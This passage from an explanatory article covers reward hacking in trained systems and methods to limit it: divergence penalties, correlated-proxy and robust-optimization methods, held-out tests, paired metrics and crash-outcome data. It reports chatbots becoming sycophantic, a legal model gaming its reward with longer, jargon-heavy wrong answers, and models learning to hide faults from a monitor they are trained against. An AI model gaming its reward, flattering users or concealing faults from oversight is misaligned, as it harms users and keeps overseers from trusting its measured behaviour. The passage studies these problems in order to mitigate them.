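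Many developers penalize divergence during training. In these experiments the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve quality at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. They also calculate that collecting new ratings and retraining the reward model in *k* rounds would add β*d* log *k* to the gain. Retraining would correct a reward model that misjudges what raters want, but it wouldn't help if the raters prefer flattery, because the experiment treats their preferences as the truth.

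*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem at three model sizes in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) shows that divergence is a poor guide to when to stop training. Under a method that rewards varied output instead of penalizing divergence, models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted without collapsing immediately, but a 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimized severely at similar divergence.

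Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how the limit on divergence should depend on the amount of preference data. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted divergence. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million doubles log *M*, so the limit should only about double, which raises the best achievable gain by about 41%.

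They tested the data part of this formula with up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, that part explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57.1% for a straight line. They selected or reweighted existing replies and used a model to supply the preferences, so the formula still needs testing on human ratings and on chatbots that developers actually train.

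### Penalizing unfamiliar behavior

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a few self-driving cars to improve the flow of simulated traffic. The goal was to shorten everyone's commute, but the reward was average speed, which is correlated with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic. After training, the self-driving cars blocked an on-ramp, which let highway traffic move freely and raised the average speed while the cars on the ramp sat still.

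Their definition of reward hacking starts from a base policy, the system's ordinary behavior before optimization. A reward is a correlated proxy if its correlation *r* with the true reward is positive under that behavior. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. The definition therefore excludes measures that never tracked the goal and cases where the true reward improves only a little. By this test, the April 2025 GPT-4o update was reward hacking only if it was worse overall than the version it replaced.

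The definition leads to a penalty. Instead of maximizing the proxy reward alone, the developer maximizes

proxy reward − σ√(1 − *r*²) × √χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. With a correlation of 0.6, the factor √(1 − *r*²) is 0.8. With a correlation of 0.95, it is about 0.31, so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty.

Chi-squared divergence (χ²) compares how often the trained system and the base policy reach each situation and take each action there. It is the ratio of the trained system's frequency to the base policy's, averaged over what the trained system does, minus 1. If a trained car spends 10% of its time in a situation where the base policy spends 1%, √χ² is 0.90 and the KL divergence is 0.14. If the base policy spends only 0.01% of its time there, √χ² rises elevenfold, to 10, while KL divergence rises only about fourfold, to 0.60. The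 new penalty is therefore much harsher than a KL penalty on behavior that was very rare before training, where nobody has checked that the proxy works.

Chatbot developers usually compare the probabilities of individual choices rather than how often the system reaches each situation. The two comparisons are equivalent for single replies, but small changes can add up over a long sequence. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a controller that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy's choices, yet the patient's blood glucose went far outside the healthy range. A car that brakes a little later each time could similarly end up in a dangerous situation.

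Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better. In the tomato-watering game, the proxy also rewards a robot for standing where all the plants look watered.

| | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on choices | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
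| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training with the χ² penalty always did better than the base policy, and training without a penalty always did worse. For the chatbot, though, the results for the two penalties differed by less than the variation between runs.

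The researchers reported each penalty's results at the strength that scored best on the true reward, which a developer normally can't observe. Both kinds of penalty also preserve the base policy's faults. If the starting chatbot is sycophantic, keeping the trained chatbot close to it preserves the sycophancy.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a more cautious approach. They assume that the true reward could be any function with correlation *r* to the proxy, and train the system to do as well as possible under the worst one. This amounts to maximizing

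*rP* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *P*²),

where *P* is the average proxy reward in standard deviations above the base policy's. If *r* is 0.6, *P* is 0.9 and χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.19 standard deviations. If *P* is only 0.7, the result is −0.15, and the true reward could fall.

They used the same five kinds of task, with five runs each, and chose the *r* with the best worst-case result. In the next table, zero is the base policy's score. The worst-case scores leave out behavior the base policy never showed.

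| | True reward, earlier penalty | True reward, robust version | Worst case, earlier penalty | Worst case, robust version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose control | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Tomato watering | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

The robust version had a better worst-case score in all five settings but a lower true reward in three. The method trains on the worst-case score, so that score isn't an independent check.

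The results depend heavily on *r*, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. On the traffic task's original scale, the base policy scored −1,004. The robust version scored higher at *r* = 0.3 and 0.4 but lower at the other seven values they tried, which is reward hacking by the definition above. The earlier penalty scored lower than the base policy at two of nine matching strengths. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating *r* from a subset of cases where the true reward is known. For a chatbot, experts could grade a sample of replies.

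### Keeping some measures out of training

A held-out measure can show that a model is getting worse while its trained score is still improving. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose reward rose throughout training. On 84 held-out questions, its accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, less than a tenth of the way through training. By the end, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers had become 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

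The held-out measure has to test the system trained on the reward, not just the reward itself. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained AI judges to pick the better of two stories, then used the judges to train story-writing models. Judges that reasoned before choosing were more accurate on a fixed test at every size. But in seven of eight comparisons, judges that answered immediately trained better writers, as graded by a larger judge. In a separate test, more training raised one judge's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3% but made it worse at training a writer.

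The larger judge was only partly independent, because it belonged to the same model family as the smaller ones and had supplied the labels for training them. A different judge compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the one from the immediate-answer group in 42, which is too close to half to show a clear preference. In one of the winning cases, 94% of the stories had the same opening line. Counting repeated openings is crude, but nobody had trained on that count, and it revealed a fault that the larger judge's ratings had not.

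Raychev and colleagues also caution that they reused the same 1,000 records to check the larger judge, the smaller judges and the writers. Reusing a test can make its scores misleading even if the test is never used in training. Suppose a company picks the best-scoring of five chatbot versions for each launch, using a fixed set of sycophancy questions. The versions are equally sycophantic overall, but quirks in their answers to these questions shift their scores at random, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The winner will score about 1.2 points better than average. If the next five versions inherit its quirks and add their own, ten launches will improve the score by about 12 points without making the chatbot any less sycophantic.

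Writing new questions for each launch would remove these quirks, but it wouldn't fix a flaw in how the test defines sycophancy. Using the test as a pass mark also makes it less reliable more slowly than using it to rank versions. If the company rejects only the worst-scoring fifth of versions, the rest look about 0.35 points better than they are, compared with 1.2 under a ranking. OpenAI's promise to let qualitative concerns block a launch uses testers' judgment in a similar way, to reject versions rather than rank them.

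Training a model against a monitor can also teach the model to hide whatever the monitor looks for. When a held-out test reveals a fault in the model, the obvious fix is to train on the test's results, but the company then needs a new test because the model may have learned to hide the fault from the old one.

### Pairing measures and checking the worst-affected group

Developers can pair a signal with a second one that gets worse when the first improves without the system becoming safer. In the invented braking example from the Uber case, the developer could accept an update only if neither false alarms nor missed hazards increase. Under that rule, it would reject the stricter threshold and accept the better recognition software. The two numbers need to stay separate, because in a single weighted score 890 fewer false alarms could outweigh two missed hazards.

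Crash records contain a similar pair of measures, since a car that brakes needlessly risks being hit from behind and one that brakes too late hits the vehicle in front. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas. Per mile, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, and other drivers rear-ended them 40% less often. If Waymo had reduced needless braking just by making its cars slower to brake, the first figure would probably be worse. The second figure is a weaker test of the software because the driver behind also affects whether the crash happens.

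A company that trains a chatbot on user approval could also measure later regret by asking a random sample of users, a week later, whether they had followed the advice and would do so again. Suppose a new version raises thumbs-up ratings but also raises the share of users who regret following its advice from 5% to 8%. The company would need about 1,100 answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If only one user in 20 replied, it would have to ask about 21,000 people per version, which is easy for a large company. But the people worst affected may be the least likely to reply, and someone who still believes a delusion won't regret it. The company would therefore also need outside checks of whether the chatbot's claims were true.

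Averages can hide harm to a minority, as they did for the 2% of gameable users in Williams and colleagues' experiment. In the blocked on-ramp example, if 90 highway cars speed up from 50 to 60 mph while 10 ramp cars slow from 30 mph to a standstill, the average speed rises from 48 to 54 mph. Reporting the two groups separately shows the harm, provided the developer knows which groups to separate.

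When a company doesn't know which groups of users to check, it can rank users by the average harm score of their conversations and track the worst 1%. This would catch a chatbot that harms only users who like red, even if no one had thought to check favorite colors. The worst 1% will also contain many grading mistakes, so people would have to review a sample of these conversations. The company would also need several conversations from each user to tell a pattern from a single bad reply.

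### Checking against injuries and other outcomes

Injury crashes measure harm much more directly than hard stops do, and they count whether or not the software noticed the danger. Over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 841 crashes. Injury crashes were lower for every type of road user and city in these figures. The reduction was 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists, and it ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

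Waymo takes the human crash rates from police reports and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such assumption for crashes in which an airbag went off, and their rate was also 82% lower.

IIHS independently checked Waymo's record for 2021 to 2024, although it relied on Waymo for the mileage. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 4% higher than that of human drivers. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies, because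 they must report crashes but not miles.

The crash record combines all of Waymo's software versions, so it is a poor guide to any one update. Even if a faulty update had doubled injury crashes for four weeks, the overall reduction would still be about 81%. The record also covers only surface streets and has too few miles to analyze fatal crashes separately. Waymo therefore approves new versions through a separate review before release and uses the crash record to check whether that review works.

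A comparable measure for chatbots would need a count of serious harms, a measure of use and a fair comparison group. The count could cover psychiatric emergencies or suicide attempts. An A/B test of two versions would be fairer than comparing users with non-users, because those groups may have differed in how distressed they were to begin with. A company could ask participants for permission to follow up through surveys or health records.

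If one user in 10,000 has a psychiatric emergency in a given month, a trial would need about 4.3 million people on each version of the chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase. ChatGPT has enough users for that, but obtaining consent and health records from so many people would be extremely difficult. Surveys of loneliness, poor sleep or dependence would need far fewer participants because these problems are more common, though they are also less serious.

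OpenAI's month-long study with MIT came closer to measuring outcomes than OpenAI's estimates based on conversations do. But if one in 10,000 users has an emergency each month, there was only about a 10% chance that any of the study's 981 participants would have one.
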